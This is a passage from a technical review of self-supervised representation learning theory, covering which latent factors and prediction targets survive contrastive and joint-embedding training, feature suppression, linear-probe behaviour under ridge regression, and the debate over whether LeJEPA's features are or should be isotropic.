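where $A$ has full row rank, so there are at least as many features as signal variables. A linear probe can predict any linear function of the signal exactly, even if spare features contain nuisance. Two parts of the objective make this possible. Maximising the information shared with the context keeps the signal in the features, and matching the Gaussian model makes its relation to the features affine.

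Mikulasch and Zenke acknowledge that their strongest assumption is that the objective reaches a perfect optimum. This assumption replaces the usual requirement that the generator be invertible. They also prove an approximate version, in which the recovery error shrinks as the objective improves and grows when the signal is harder to predict. But this version requires the number of features to equal the number of signal variables.

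In simulations with 15 nuisance variables, recovery depended heavily on the entropy estimator used in training. Kernel density estimation, the approach related to SimCLR, gave an R-squared of 0.83 with five signal variables and 0.44 with 20. The estimator related to VICReg gave 1.00 and 0.98, but it assumes Gaussian features, which was correct for these data. A third method, which estimates only the gradient of the entropy and doesn't need that assumption, gave 1.00 and 0.99. Kernel density estimation is exact with infinite samples, so a reader could not have predicted its failure from the theorem alone.

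On pairs of Causal3DIdent images where the object's position, rotation and hue were correlated and everything else was random, the gradient method recovered all seven correlated variables with an R-squared between 0.92 and 0.98. When the lighting and background were correlated instead, it recovered each of those with an R-squared of at least 0.94. The object's position was now nuisance, but one of its coordinates still had an R-squared of 0.64, so the encoder had not removed it.

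The last test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot with random colour changes and a noisy background. The robot's dynamics did not satisfy the Gaussian assumption, but a linear probe could still read its state from the features, and a nonlinear probe did better. Probes could not do this with encoders trained with an image decoder. Those encoders consistently encoded parts of the colour changes and background noise, which a decoder has to reproduce.

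In this theory, a variable is nuisance if its value in one view can't be predicted from the other, regardless of whether it is relevant to the target. If two crops of a dog photograph share the same grass and weather, those would count as signal. If random cropping makes the dog's position in one crop unpredictable from the other, its position would be nuisance, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that a probe could find it.

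### The distance between the theorems and practice

*Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifiability theory has made the assumptions behind self-supervised learning explicit but can't yet explain why such learning succeeds. It calls for theorists to base their models of the data on experiments, and lists 12 remaining gaps between theory and practice.

Several of these problems affect linear probes. Theorists model an augmentation as a random change to the latent variables, usually with distributions that don't resemble heavy cropping. Nearly all the theorems assume infinite data and a perfectly minimised loss, but encoders with almost equal losses can learn different representations. The theorems also describe the output that the loss is applied to, whereas linear probes usually read the layer before the projection head. Reizinger and colleagues suggest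 that existing results for networks with a linear last layer may help explain why earlier layers work better, but no one had proved this at the time.

They also asked whether theorists could prove identifiability for non-contrastive methods. A year later, the theorem on latent distribution matching partly answered that question. It helps less with imperfect training, which can be a large problem even with simulated data, as shown by the spread from 0.44 to 0.99 between entropy estimators.

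A common objection to this programme is that progress in machine learning has come mostly from more data and computing power. Reizinger and colleagues reply that scaling is approaching its limits and that larger datasets can make generalisation look better than it is by including examples that used to be outside the training distribution. Neither point shows that better theory would produce better encoders, but the second gives a good reason to test recovery directly.

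### Whether recovered factors improve prediction

Much of the direct evidence on this question concerns disentanglement, in which each latent variable has a feature of its own. Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets with known latent variables, using six methods that encourage disentanglement. They could not confirm researchers' expectation that disentangled representations need fewer labels for later tasks. The random seed and the training settings also seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says slightly more cautiously that greater disentanglement does not seem to "necessarily" reduce the number of labels needed.

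Affine recovery is a different property from disentanglement, so this finding isn't evidence against it. An affinely recovered representation can mix all the latent variables together, but a least-squares probe can undo that mixing. The probe generally can't undo the curve when a disentangled feature is a nonlinear function of its latent variable.

Disentanglement can help other predictors. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) used a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells to predict whether an experimenter had disrupted a particular gene. They trained each predictor on some of the cell plates and tested it on others, so differences between plates could mislead it. Before fitting the predictor, they transformed the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then applied independent component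 analysis (ICA), which rotates features to make them as independent as possible.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the gene MTOR, it was 0.663 with the original features, 0.690 after rescaling, 0.705 after ICA, and 0.679 with a random rotation in place of ICA. Across the six genes tested, ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than the random rotation.

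The two rotations contain the same information, so the gain comes from how that information is spread across the features. The predictor was an ensemble of decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time and benefit when a single feature separates biology from differences between plates. Ridge regression would have made the same predictions after either rotation.

Rusak and colleagues used a linear probe in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary InfoNCE loses, but classification accuracy fell. Rusak and colleagues link this trade-off to the augmentations. Another possible reason is that an object's class is rarely a linear function of the latent variables. An encoder that distorts the latent space to separate classes may therefore work better with a linear classifier than one that reproduces the space faithfully.

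The same trade-off might favour AnInfoNCE for a continuous target such as orientation. Reizinger and colleagues point out that capturing orientation doesn't help an encoder on ImageNet if the classes don't depend on it. They add that few large photographic datasets have known latent variables, and those that do have only yes-or-no labels, which makes it hard to test whether recovery helps regression outside rendered scenes and simulations.

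## Which prediction targets survive self-supervised training

An encoder trained on face photographs with colour distortion may encode whether a person is smiling but not their hair colour. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* They measure recovery separately for each target because the target determines which features are core. For each one, they measure the part of the target that an encoder's features can express and relate it to how stable that part is between views.

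### The two-view operator

Take any function $g$ of a view, such as the view's average brightness. The two-view operator $T$ turns $g$ into the best guess of its value in a second view of the same input:

$$(Tg)(x)=\mathbb E[g(x^+)\mid x].$$

This step multiplies certain functions by a constant, so that $T\psi_j=\lambda_j\psi_j$. These functions are the operator's eigenfunctions, or modes. If we scale each mode to have mean 0 and variance 1, the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the mode's values in two views of one input. It is 1 if the augmentation never changes the mode, as with content in the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, and 0 if one view doesn't help predict the mode's value in the other. The ratio $v/(v+a)$ in the linear model of Van Assel and colleagues is the same quantity for a single direction.

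Luthra and colleagues study an idealised objective in which training maximises the agreement $\mathbb E[F(x)^\top F(x^+)]$ over encoders $F$ with $p$ whitened features (uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1). They prove that the best encoder spans the $p$ modes with the largest eigenvalues, provided that $\lambda_p > \lambda_{p+1}$.

A feature can be written as a mixture $\sum_j a_j\psi_j$ whose squared weights sum to 1. Its agreement between views is $\sum_j a_j^2\lambda_j$, so moving weight from a less stable mode to a more stable one always increases this agreement. If a penalty on the covariance replaces strict whitening, roughly as in VICReg, the features change in scale but still span the same modes.

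A mode is a function of the image, and several modes can depend on the same latent variable. Suppose two independent Gaussian latent variables have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 between views. The modes that depend only on the first variable are polynomials of increasing degree, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The second variable itself comes fourth, at 0.7. An encoder with three features would therefore learn three functions of the first variable and nothing about the second. Whitening alone doesn't rule out this solution, but LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement does, because the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian.

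### Captured energy and squared error

Let $y$ be a target with mean zero and $\eta(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ the best possible prediction of it from one view. The overlap of the target with mode $j$ is $b_j=\mathbb E[\eta(x)\psi_j(x)]$. The captured energy is the sum of the squared overlaps with the modes that the encoder keeps:

$$B_p=\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j^2 .$$

The best linear probe gives mode $j$ the weight $b_j$, and its expected squared error is

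$$\operatorname{Var}(y)-B_p=\big(\operatorname{Var}(y)-\mathbb E[\eta^2]\big)+\big(\mathbb E[\eta^2]-B_p\big).$$

The bracketed term containing $\operatorname{Var}(y)$ is the error that even the best nonlinear predictor would make from one view. It includes label noise and anything the augmentation hid, which Lin and Mei's augmentation error also measures. The other bracketed term is the error from the modes that training discarded. The probe's R-squared is $B_p/\operatorname{Var}(y)$. Luthra and colleagues use labels of 1 and −1, but the same algebra holds for a continuous target.

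Suppose random cropping leaves three modes: scene brightness ($\lambda=0.9$), the darkness of a dog's coat ($\lambda=0.6$) and the dog's horizontal position within the crop ($\lambda=0.2$). An encoder with two features keeps brightness and coat darkness. The table shows three noise-free targets with variance 1.

| Target | Squared overlaps with the three modes | Captured energy | Squared error of the probe |
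|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × brightness + 0.6 × coat | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 × brightness + 0.6 × position | 0.64, 0, 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Position | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If training used colour distortion instead of cropping, position would probably be the most stable of the three modes, and the last target would survive. Ericsson and Gouk found this pattern when they predicted facial landmarks from encoders trained with different augmentations.

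The most stable modes are also the safest features to use when the target is unknown but likely to change little between views. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) proves that, for a fixed number of features, these modes minimise the worst-case squared error of a linear predictor over all such targets. *Contextures* (2025) gives a similar optimality result for targets compatible with the views, and adds that arguably no representation is good for every task.

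We can bound the worst-case loss using the overlaps. If the noise-free target differs between two views by $\delta$ in mean square, then $\delta=2\sum_j b_j^2(1-\lambda_j)$, so the discarded energy is at most $\delta/\big(2(1-\lambda_{p+1})\big)$. For a target with variance 1 and $\delta=0.1$, at most 10% of the variance is lost when $\lambda_{p+1}=0.5$. If $\lambda_{p+1}$ were 0.99, there would be more stable modes than the $p$ features could represent, and the bound would be 5, which is uninformative because it exceeds the target's total variance.

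### Forty attributes of faces

Luthra and colleagues tested their account on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two ResNet-50 encoders on these photographs, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, a method that whitens the features. They also used three public encoders pretrained on ImageNet: VICReg, Barlow Twins (a related joint-embedding method) and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image regions. They used unlabelled pairs of views to estimate which directions in each encoder's features were most stable, then measured how much of each attribute the leading directions captured.

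Captured energy varied widely across the 40 attributes, which a single average score would not show. For the most recoverable attributes, it approached 1 with a moderate number of directions, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. Trained encoders captured more energy than untrained ones across a broad range of sizes.

An encoder's stable directions, chosen without labels, captured nearly as much energy as all of its features. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the median absolute difference was below 0.05. The stable directions numbered 763 of 2,048 for VICReg and 263 of 1,280 for I-JEPA, so a much smaller space held most of what a probe could use. For the encoders trained on CelebA, close agreement was almost automatic, since with VICReg, for instance, the procedure kept 2,046 of the 2,048 directions.

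This is weaker evidence than a test of the theorem itself would be. The directions come from the encoder's own features, so the comparison can't reveal a stable mode of the images that the encoder never learned. For I-JEPA, the pairs of views came from ordinary augmentations rather than the masks used in its training. Calculating the overlap with a given attribute also still requires labels. Without them, one can find which directions are stable but not which targets depend on those directions.

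Keeping more modes never lowers the captured energy, but it makes the predictor harder to fit. Luthra and colleagues prove that a nearest-centroid classifier with $m$ labelled examples per class has an expected error of at most

$$1-B_p+\frac{p-B_p}{m}+\frac{1-B_p}{1-B_p+2mB_p}.$$

For the attribute that separates men from women, the bound for the W-MSE encoder was 0.49 with one example per class, 0.25 with five and 0.16 with 500. Each value uses the best number of features for that number of examples, which grew as examples were added. Earlier bounds of this kind exceeded 1 for the same attribute, even with 500 examples per class.

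The theory assumes balanced binary targets, whitened features and an encoder that reaches the optimum with unlimited data. The formula for squared error does not require binary labels, but every attribute in the CelebA experiments was binary. An equivalent experiment for regression would measure the captured energy of continuous targets, such as head angle.

### The spectral contrastive loss

Contrastive learning can also find the stable modes. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes the views as a graph. Every possible view is a node, and the weight of the edge between two views is the probability of drawing that pair from a random input. After normalisation, the matrix of edge weights has the same eigenvalues as the two-view operator.

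The best approximation of this matrix with $k$ features uses its top $k$ eigenvectors. HaoChen and colleagues show that the squared error of the approximation equals, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn input. This spectral contrastive loss resembles SimCLR's and gave similar accuracy in their experiments.

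They then bound the error of a linear classifier on the features. Let $\alpha$ be the error of some classifier that predicts an image's class from a single view. Now divide the graph into $i$ parts and calculate, for each part, the share of its edge weight that leads outside. Let $\rho_i$ be the largest of these shares, under the division that makes the largest share as small as possible. With at least twice as many features as classes, and a network that can represent a minimiser of the loss, the probe's error is at most of order

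$$\alpha/\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound is small if different classes almost never share a view and the graph has too few natural clusters to split into $k/2$ weakly connected parts.

Two photographs of French bulldogs may look very different, but a chain of intermediate photographs can connect them, each sharing possible views with the next. So the theorem doesn't require the two views to be independent given the label, an assumption that the simplest results of Lee, Lei and colleagues do make. The number of labeled examples it requires grows only linearly with the number of features.

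The guarantee does not cover quantities that vary within a cluster. If each breed of dog is a separate cluster, an encoder with one feature per breed would lose the dog's distance from the camera, as in class collapse. Additional features would encode the most stable variation within breeds, but whether that includes distance depends on the augmentation.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, make a different case for why classes survive. They compare the ordinary contrastive loss with one that uses labels to exclude negatives from the same class, and prove that the difference between the two losses shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one negative in 1,000 belongs to the same class, so excluding it changes little. But the same holds if the labels describe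 1,000 equally common kinds of background, so we can't tell from this argument whether class or background survives.

### The architecture's part in the result

All of these results assume that the encoder can represent any mode, or at least the best ones. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that such guarantees can be vacuous. If no two inputs share a view, the graph splits into one component per input, and every function of the original input has an eigenvalue of 1. When an encoder has fewer features than there are inputs, its features can capture only some of these functions, and the loss does not favor the useful ones.

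They prove that in this situation one can reassign any low-dimensional encoder's features among the inputs so that the contrastive loss is no higher but a linear classifier does little better than guessing. No bound that depends only on the views and the loss can rule out such an encoder.

In a simple example, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label depends on a few of the coordinates. The augmentation leaves those coordinates alone and multiplies all the others by the same random number between 0 and 1. The signs of the shrunken coordinates still identify the input, even though the augmentation looks ideal.

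| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Useless encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| The same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss has the best features. A linear encoder can't represent the useless solution. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the label depends on one coordinate, any linear encoder whose loss is close to the minimum for linear encoders must classify well.

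To test how much views overlap in real data, they also trained a ResNet-18 to recognise which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from a single class a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views. This suggests that common augmentations leave little overlap, but it doesn't prove there is none. HaoChen and colleagues expect a graph built from an actual dataset to be nearly empty, but their own graph contains every image that could occur, including near-duplicates absent from a sample of 5,000.

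The effect of architecture is easier to see when augmented views of different inputs don't overlap. Saunshi and colleagues removed the overlap in CIFAR-10 by adding a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but probes on their features had close to chance accuracy. The ResNet did not use the pixels and still produced good features. On news articles, simple bag-of-words encoders reached about 90% accuracy under all four augmentations, while transformers failed under some of them.

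The captured-energy account can accommodate this if we count only the modes that a network can represent. Saunshi and colleagues prove a bound that counts only these modes for encoders that are linear in a fixed set of features. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend the idea to other networks of limited capacity, which recover clusters that suit the architecture and miss many others. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when the views aren't diverse enough, contrastive training fails to recover the geometry of the latent variables at any sample size unless the network's structure constrains it.

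### Features that both views contain

A target can also be lost when both views contain everything needed to predict it. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied this problem, called feature suppression, by building datasets in which two sets of features compete.

One dataset places two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. Chen, Luo and Li trained a model with random crops, then fitted a separate linear classifier for each size of digit. The table shows the accuracy on the small digit.

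| Width of the other digit | Supervised (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

At the higher temperature, accuracy on the small digit eventually fell close to the roughly 17% that an untrained network scored, so the features had lost almost all information about that digit. Accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97%. The supervised encoder kept information about both digits because its labels depended on both.

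Another dataset overlays digits on ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits grew, probes on SimCLR's features became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. The accuracy of a network trained with ImageNet labels barely changed.

The most extreme dataset adds extra channels to each image that encode a random number in binary. The augmentation doesn't alter these channels, so both views contain the same number. A few bits were enough to ruin the features for recognising handwritten digits, whatever the batch size or contrastive loss. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also did worse in preliminary experiments.

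The two-view operator helps explain why so few bits do so much damage. With $n$ random bits, there are $2^n-1$ uncorrelated nonconstant functions, all with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Seven bits therefore supply 127 perfectly stable modes, which could fill almost all of the 128 outputs to which Chen, Luo and Li applied the loss in their standard ImageNet set-up.

An encoder could also nearly solve the contrastive task using only the bits. In a batch of 1,024 images, each view has 2,046 negatives, and only about two of them share the view's ten-bit number. The encoder could therefore narrow the candidates to about three, reducing the loss from 7.6 to roughly 1.1. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar effect with a watermark specific to each CIFAR-10 image, which made SimCLR's loss drop quickly to zero.

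A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the whole image, was affected much less by the random bits. This reverses Ji and colleagues' ranking of the two kinds of training, because here the random bits are identical in both views. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic, so the experiments show that suppression can be severe but not how common it is in ordinary photographs.

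#### Why training prefers the easy features

The loss alone doesn't determine which features an encoder ignores. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, for any single feature there are two encoders that both minimise InfoNCE, one that distinguishes the feature's values and one that ignores them.

Xue and colleagues propose that training favours simple solutions among those that achieve the same loss. They study a linear encoder with the spectral contrastive loss, where the augmentation changes only the noise. All the features are then equally stable between views, but they differ in variance. To bring a feature to the scale that the loss requires, the encoder needs weights whose squares sum to 4 if the feature's variance is 0.25, but only 0.25 if its variance is 4.

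If the encoder has too few outputs to represent every feature, the loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights keeps the features with the largest variance. It drops the feature that determines the class if that feature's variance is too small, even though another encoder with the same loss would keep it. Contrastive learning therefore selects features by variance, as a linear autoencoder does, but only among features that the augmentation leaves intact.

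Giving the encoder more outputs doesn't always help it learn the class feature. Xue and colleagues analyse a case where augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but preserves the irrelevant ones, which are so numerous that almost every training image has a unique one. The loss minimiser with the smallest weights then does not encode the class feature, however many outputs the encoder has.

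They don't prove that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. In their simulations of a linear encoder, gradient descent behaved as if it did, learning the class feature until the variance of a competing feature became larger.

#### Remedies

In theory, giving the encoder more outputs should help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to the images of CIFAR-100, which have 100 classes in 20 broader groups. Widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised probe accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5% on the classes and from 23.5% to 57.4% on the groups. A wider network is also more powerful, so the additional outputs may not explain the whole gain. On handwritten digits with 15 random bits, adding outputs didn't solve the problem.

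Training with labels can preserve features that unlabelled training would suppress, but only if someone already knows which target matters. On digits with random bits, adding a supervised contrastive loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, accuracy on the broader groups was 52.3% without labels, 61.1% with the supervised loss alone, and 63.9% with the combined loss.

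Lowering SimCLR's temperature delayed suppression in the experiment with two digits but didn't prevent it. A more common remedy is an augmentation that disrupts the easy feature. Colour distortion, for example, disrupts the colours that crops of an image share. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that disrupting easy features is an important part of what augmentations do, besides teaching the encoder to ignore certain changes. But such an augmentation may also remove a prediction target, as colour distortion removes hue.

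Other proposals change the objective. One adds a reconstruction loss, which *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) considers too computationally demanding for large-scale image-text training. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) treats contrastive learning as nonlinear dimension reduction and applies it to diagnosing leukaemia from blood smears. Adding data may not be enough. In experiments with audio and captions, *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) found that more explicitly captioned data did not restore a suppressed feature, and that the structure of the collection mattered instead.

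### More targets, more labels for each

Broader pretraining data should allow an encoder to serve more targets, but each target then gets a smaller share of the encoder's capacity. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyse this in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, using a linear encoder and $T$ tasks. Each task depends on $r$ features, with $s$ shared by all tasks and $r-s$ specific to that task. The encoder's total squared weights are limited, so giving more weight to some features leaves less for others.

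Suppose half of each task's features are shared across tasks and the other half are private to that task. An encoder trained on data from one task gives all $r$ of that task's features a weight of 1. An encoder trained on an even mixture of $T$ tasks also gives the shared features a weight of 1, but the private features of all the tasks must divide what is left, so each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt T$. With four tasks, that weight is $1/2$. The probe then needs larger coefficients on the private features to compensate, which makes it harder to estimate from few labels.

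With $m$ labels, the error bound for the target task is of order $\sqrt{r/m}$ for the specialised encoder and $\sqrt{Tr/m}$ for the general one. With four tasks, the general encoder therefore needs four times as many labels to reach the same bound. On any task other than the target, a probe on the specialised encoder can use only the shared features, and more labels would not make up for the missing ones. The general encoder's error bound falls towards zero on every task as the number of labels grows. The analysis covers prediction losses with a bounded slope, including absolute error in regression.

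Shi and colleagues looked for this trade-off in real images by pretraining ResNet-18s with MoCo-v2 on increasingly varied data. They started with CINIC-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and added house numbers, traffic signs and small ImageNet images in turn. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining data | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| + house numbers | 85.2 | 93.4 |
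| + traffic signs | 82.1 | 93.4 |
| + ImageNet images | 75.6 | 92.9 |

Average probe accuracy over the four pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, a much smaller change than the loss on CIFAR-10. Similarly, ReLICv2's ImageNet accuracy fell when Tomasev and colleagues pretrained it on a larger, less curated collection.

A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain all of the 13-point drop, because the probes used the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The features had probably lost some of the information, or no longer held it in a form that a linear predictor could use. Fine-tuning recovered almost all of the accuracy. Adding a contrastive loss on the target task's own images during fine-tuning raised accuracy by another 0.7 to 0.9 points.

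## How the spread of the features affects a linear probe

An encoder can retain a feature but make it hard to use by giving it a small variance, as with the half-weight features in Shi and colleagues' analysis. Such features need large coefficients, which ridge regression penalises, so two encoders with the same linear information can lead to different predictions.

### Ridge regression on two features

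Take centred, uncorrelated features, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of feature $i$. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient of that feature by

$$s_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the ridge penalty divided by the number of labels. A feature with a variance much larger than $\gamma$ keeps almost all of its coefficient, and one with a variance of exactly $\gamma$ keeps half. If the penalty stays the same, each additional label lowers $\gamma$ and the shrinkage fades.

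Suppose one encoder has two features with variance 1, and another has the same two features rescaled to variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The target is one of the features, scaled to variance 1, plus label noise of variance 1. With 20 labels and a target that depends on feature $j$, the probe's expected squared error, beyond the label noise that no predictor can avoid, is about

$$(1-s_j)^2+\frac{1}{20}\big(s_1^2+s_2^2\big).$$

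The first term is the bias from shrinking the coefficient, and the second is the error from estimating both coefficients with noisy labels. The last column of the table uses the penalty that minimises the error in each row.

| Feature variances | Target depends on | Error at $\gamma=0.1$ | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Either feature | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | The strong feature | 0.060 | 0.056 |
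| 1.9 and 0.1 | The weak feature | 0.308 | 0.097 |

Unequal variances help when the target depends on the strong feature, because the penalty suppresses the irrelevant feature and barely affects the relevant one. When the target depends on the weak feature, the same penalty more than triples the error. A penalty suited to the features removes most of that added error, but a good penalty is hard to find from 20 labels.

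With the best penalties, the unequal encoder has a lower average error over the two targets than the other encoder (0.077 against 0.091), but still a higher worst-case error. With no penalty, every row would have an error of 0.1, since least squares undoes any rescaling.

### Why LeJEPA aims for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun designed LeJEPA for the worst-case target. They compare encoders whose features span the same space and have the same total variance. They prove that if the variances are unequal, there is always some target for which ridge regression gives more biased coefficients than equal variances would. Their proof uses a target that depends on the lowest-variance feature. When the target depends on the highest-variance feature, as in the example, unequal variances give less bias.

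Equal variances also help when the probe is fit with a ridge penalty, because the penalty shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor and the estimated weights still point in the right direction. In simulations of regression and classification, Balestriero and LeCun found this only with equal variances.

Their result on variance concerns ordinary least squares. With $n$ labels and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variances of the coefficients add up to about

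$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i},$$

which is smallest when all the $\lambda_i$ are equal. In the two-feature example, the sum is 0.10 for the equal encoder and 0.53 for the unequal one. But the prediction error is the same for both, because the badly estimated coefficient multiplies a feature that hardly varies. The result therefore matters for interpreting the coefficients, or for new data in which the weak feature varies more than it did in the labelled data. It doesn't show that unequal variances raise the error on data like those used to fit the probe.

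These arguments concern only the covariance of the features and would be satisfied by any distribution with equal variances and no correlations. The case for a Gaussian comes from a separate analysis of two nonparametric predictors, nearest-neighbour averaging within a fixed radius and kernel regression, which gives closer examples more weight. Both predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples. If the examples are denser on one side of the new input, the average leans towards that side. The squared bias that results depends on the distribution $p$ of the features through

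$$J(p)=\int\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2\,p(z)\,dz .$$

Among distributions with covariance $\Sigma$, the Gaussian has the smallest $J$, equal to the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}$. With the total variance fixed, this trace is smallest when the variances are equal. In the example, the trace is 2 for the equal encoder and 10.5 for the unequal one.

Balestriero and LeCun conclude that an isotropic Gaussian, one with the same variance in every direction, minimises the worst-case risk over unknown tasks. Their nearest-neighbour theorem assumes that the target is, on average, equally sensitive to every direction in feature space. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about future tasks, but it excludes cases where useful targets tend to depend on the strong features. They also take the information in the features as given, so their argument can't show that an encoder with Gaussian features has kept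 the core features.

#### Linear-probe results

LeJEPA adds a regulariser called SIGReg to a loss that makes the features of different views agree. SIGReg projects a batch of feature vectors onto random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard normal distribution. The LeJEPA paper recommends a SIGReg weight of 0.05.

A linear probe on LeJEPA's features reached 79% on ImageNet with a ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. Balestriero and LeCun also trained about 50 smaller networks from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and probes on all of them scored between 91.5% and 95%. These results show that the method trains reliably, but they don't show that the spread of the features causes the accuracy.

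The transfer experiments come closer to testing the theory because they vary the number of labels. The table gives the average accuracy of probes on eight image datasets. I-JEPA + STOP is I-JEPA with added randomness in its prediction task.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | 1 label per class (%) | 10 labels per class (%) | All labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 | 29.6 | 61.0 | 79.5 |
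| LeJEPA, ConvNeXt V2-H | 660 | 31.6 | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632 | 30.2 | 60.5 | 78.5 |
| I-JEPA + STOP, ViT-H | 632 | 32.1 | 62.9 | 80.7 |

The LeJEPA ViT-L was slightly behind I-JEPA with one label per class and a point ahead with all the labels. If an even spread helps most when labels are scarce, LeJEPA should have had its largest advantage with one label. But the LeJEPA model was half the size of the I-JEPA model and trained for 100 epochs instead of 300, so the comparison is better evidence of LeJEPA's efficiency than of the effect of equal variances. I-JEPA + STOP had the highest average in every column.

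### The dispute over isotropy

Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA does not produce isotropic Gaussian features and should not.

The first experiment tested whether SIGReg can detect features that occupy too few dimensions. It confined batches of 256 feature vectors to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. Used as a statistical test at the 5% level, SIGReg accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32. Features can therefore have a low SIGReg value even when they have no variance in half of their directions.

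Sampling noise explains most of this weakness. Even if the features are isotropic, the variance of 256 projections fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the features fill 48 of 64 dimensions evenly, the true variance differs between random directions by about 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from that noise. Testing more directions doesn't help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 reduces the noise to about 0.04, and SIGReg then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

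Das and Chaudhari also measured the spread of LeJEPA features during training on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs. They used the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals the number of dimensions when all the variances are equal. It is 2 for the equal encoder in the two-feature example and 1.1 for the unequal one. For a 64-dimensional LeJEPA encoder, it was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. They computed it on 10,000 images, enough that sampling noise would barely lower it. The features were thus far from isotropic, though they became more even as training went on.

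#### Whether features should be isotropic

Das and Chaudhari point out that equal variances are optimal only in the worst case over all tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. In the two-feature example, if most targets depended on the strong feature, a user would do better with the unequal encoder, despite its larger error on the rare target that depends on the weak feature.

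Their other objection is that the two parts of LeJEPA's loss conflict. One part pushes the features toward an isotropic Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. The other part makes views of the same image agree. It is roughly a sum of $\rho_i^2D_i$ over the images, where $\rho_i$ is the length of image $i$'s feature vector and $D_i$ is how much the directions of its views disagree. Training can lower this sum by giving shorter vectors to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. Those images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

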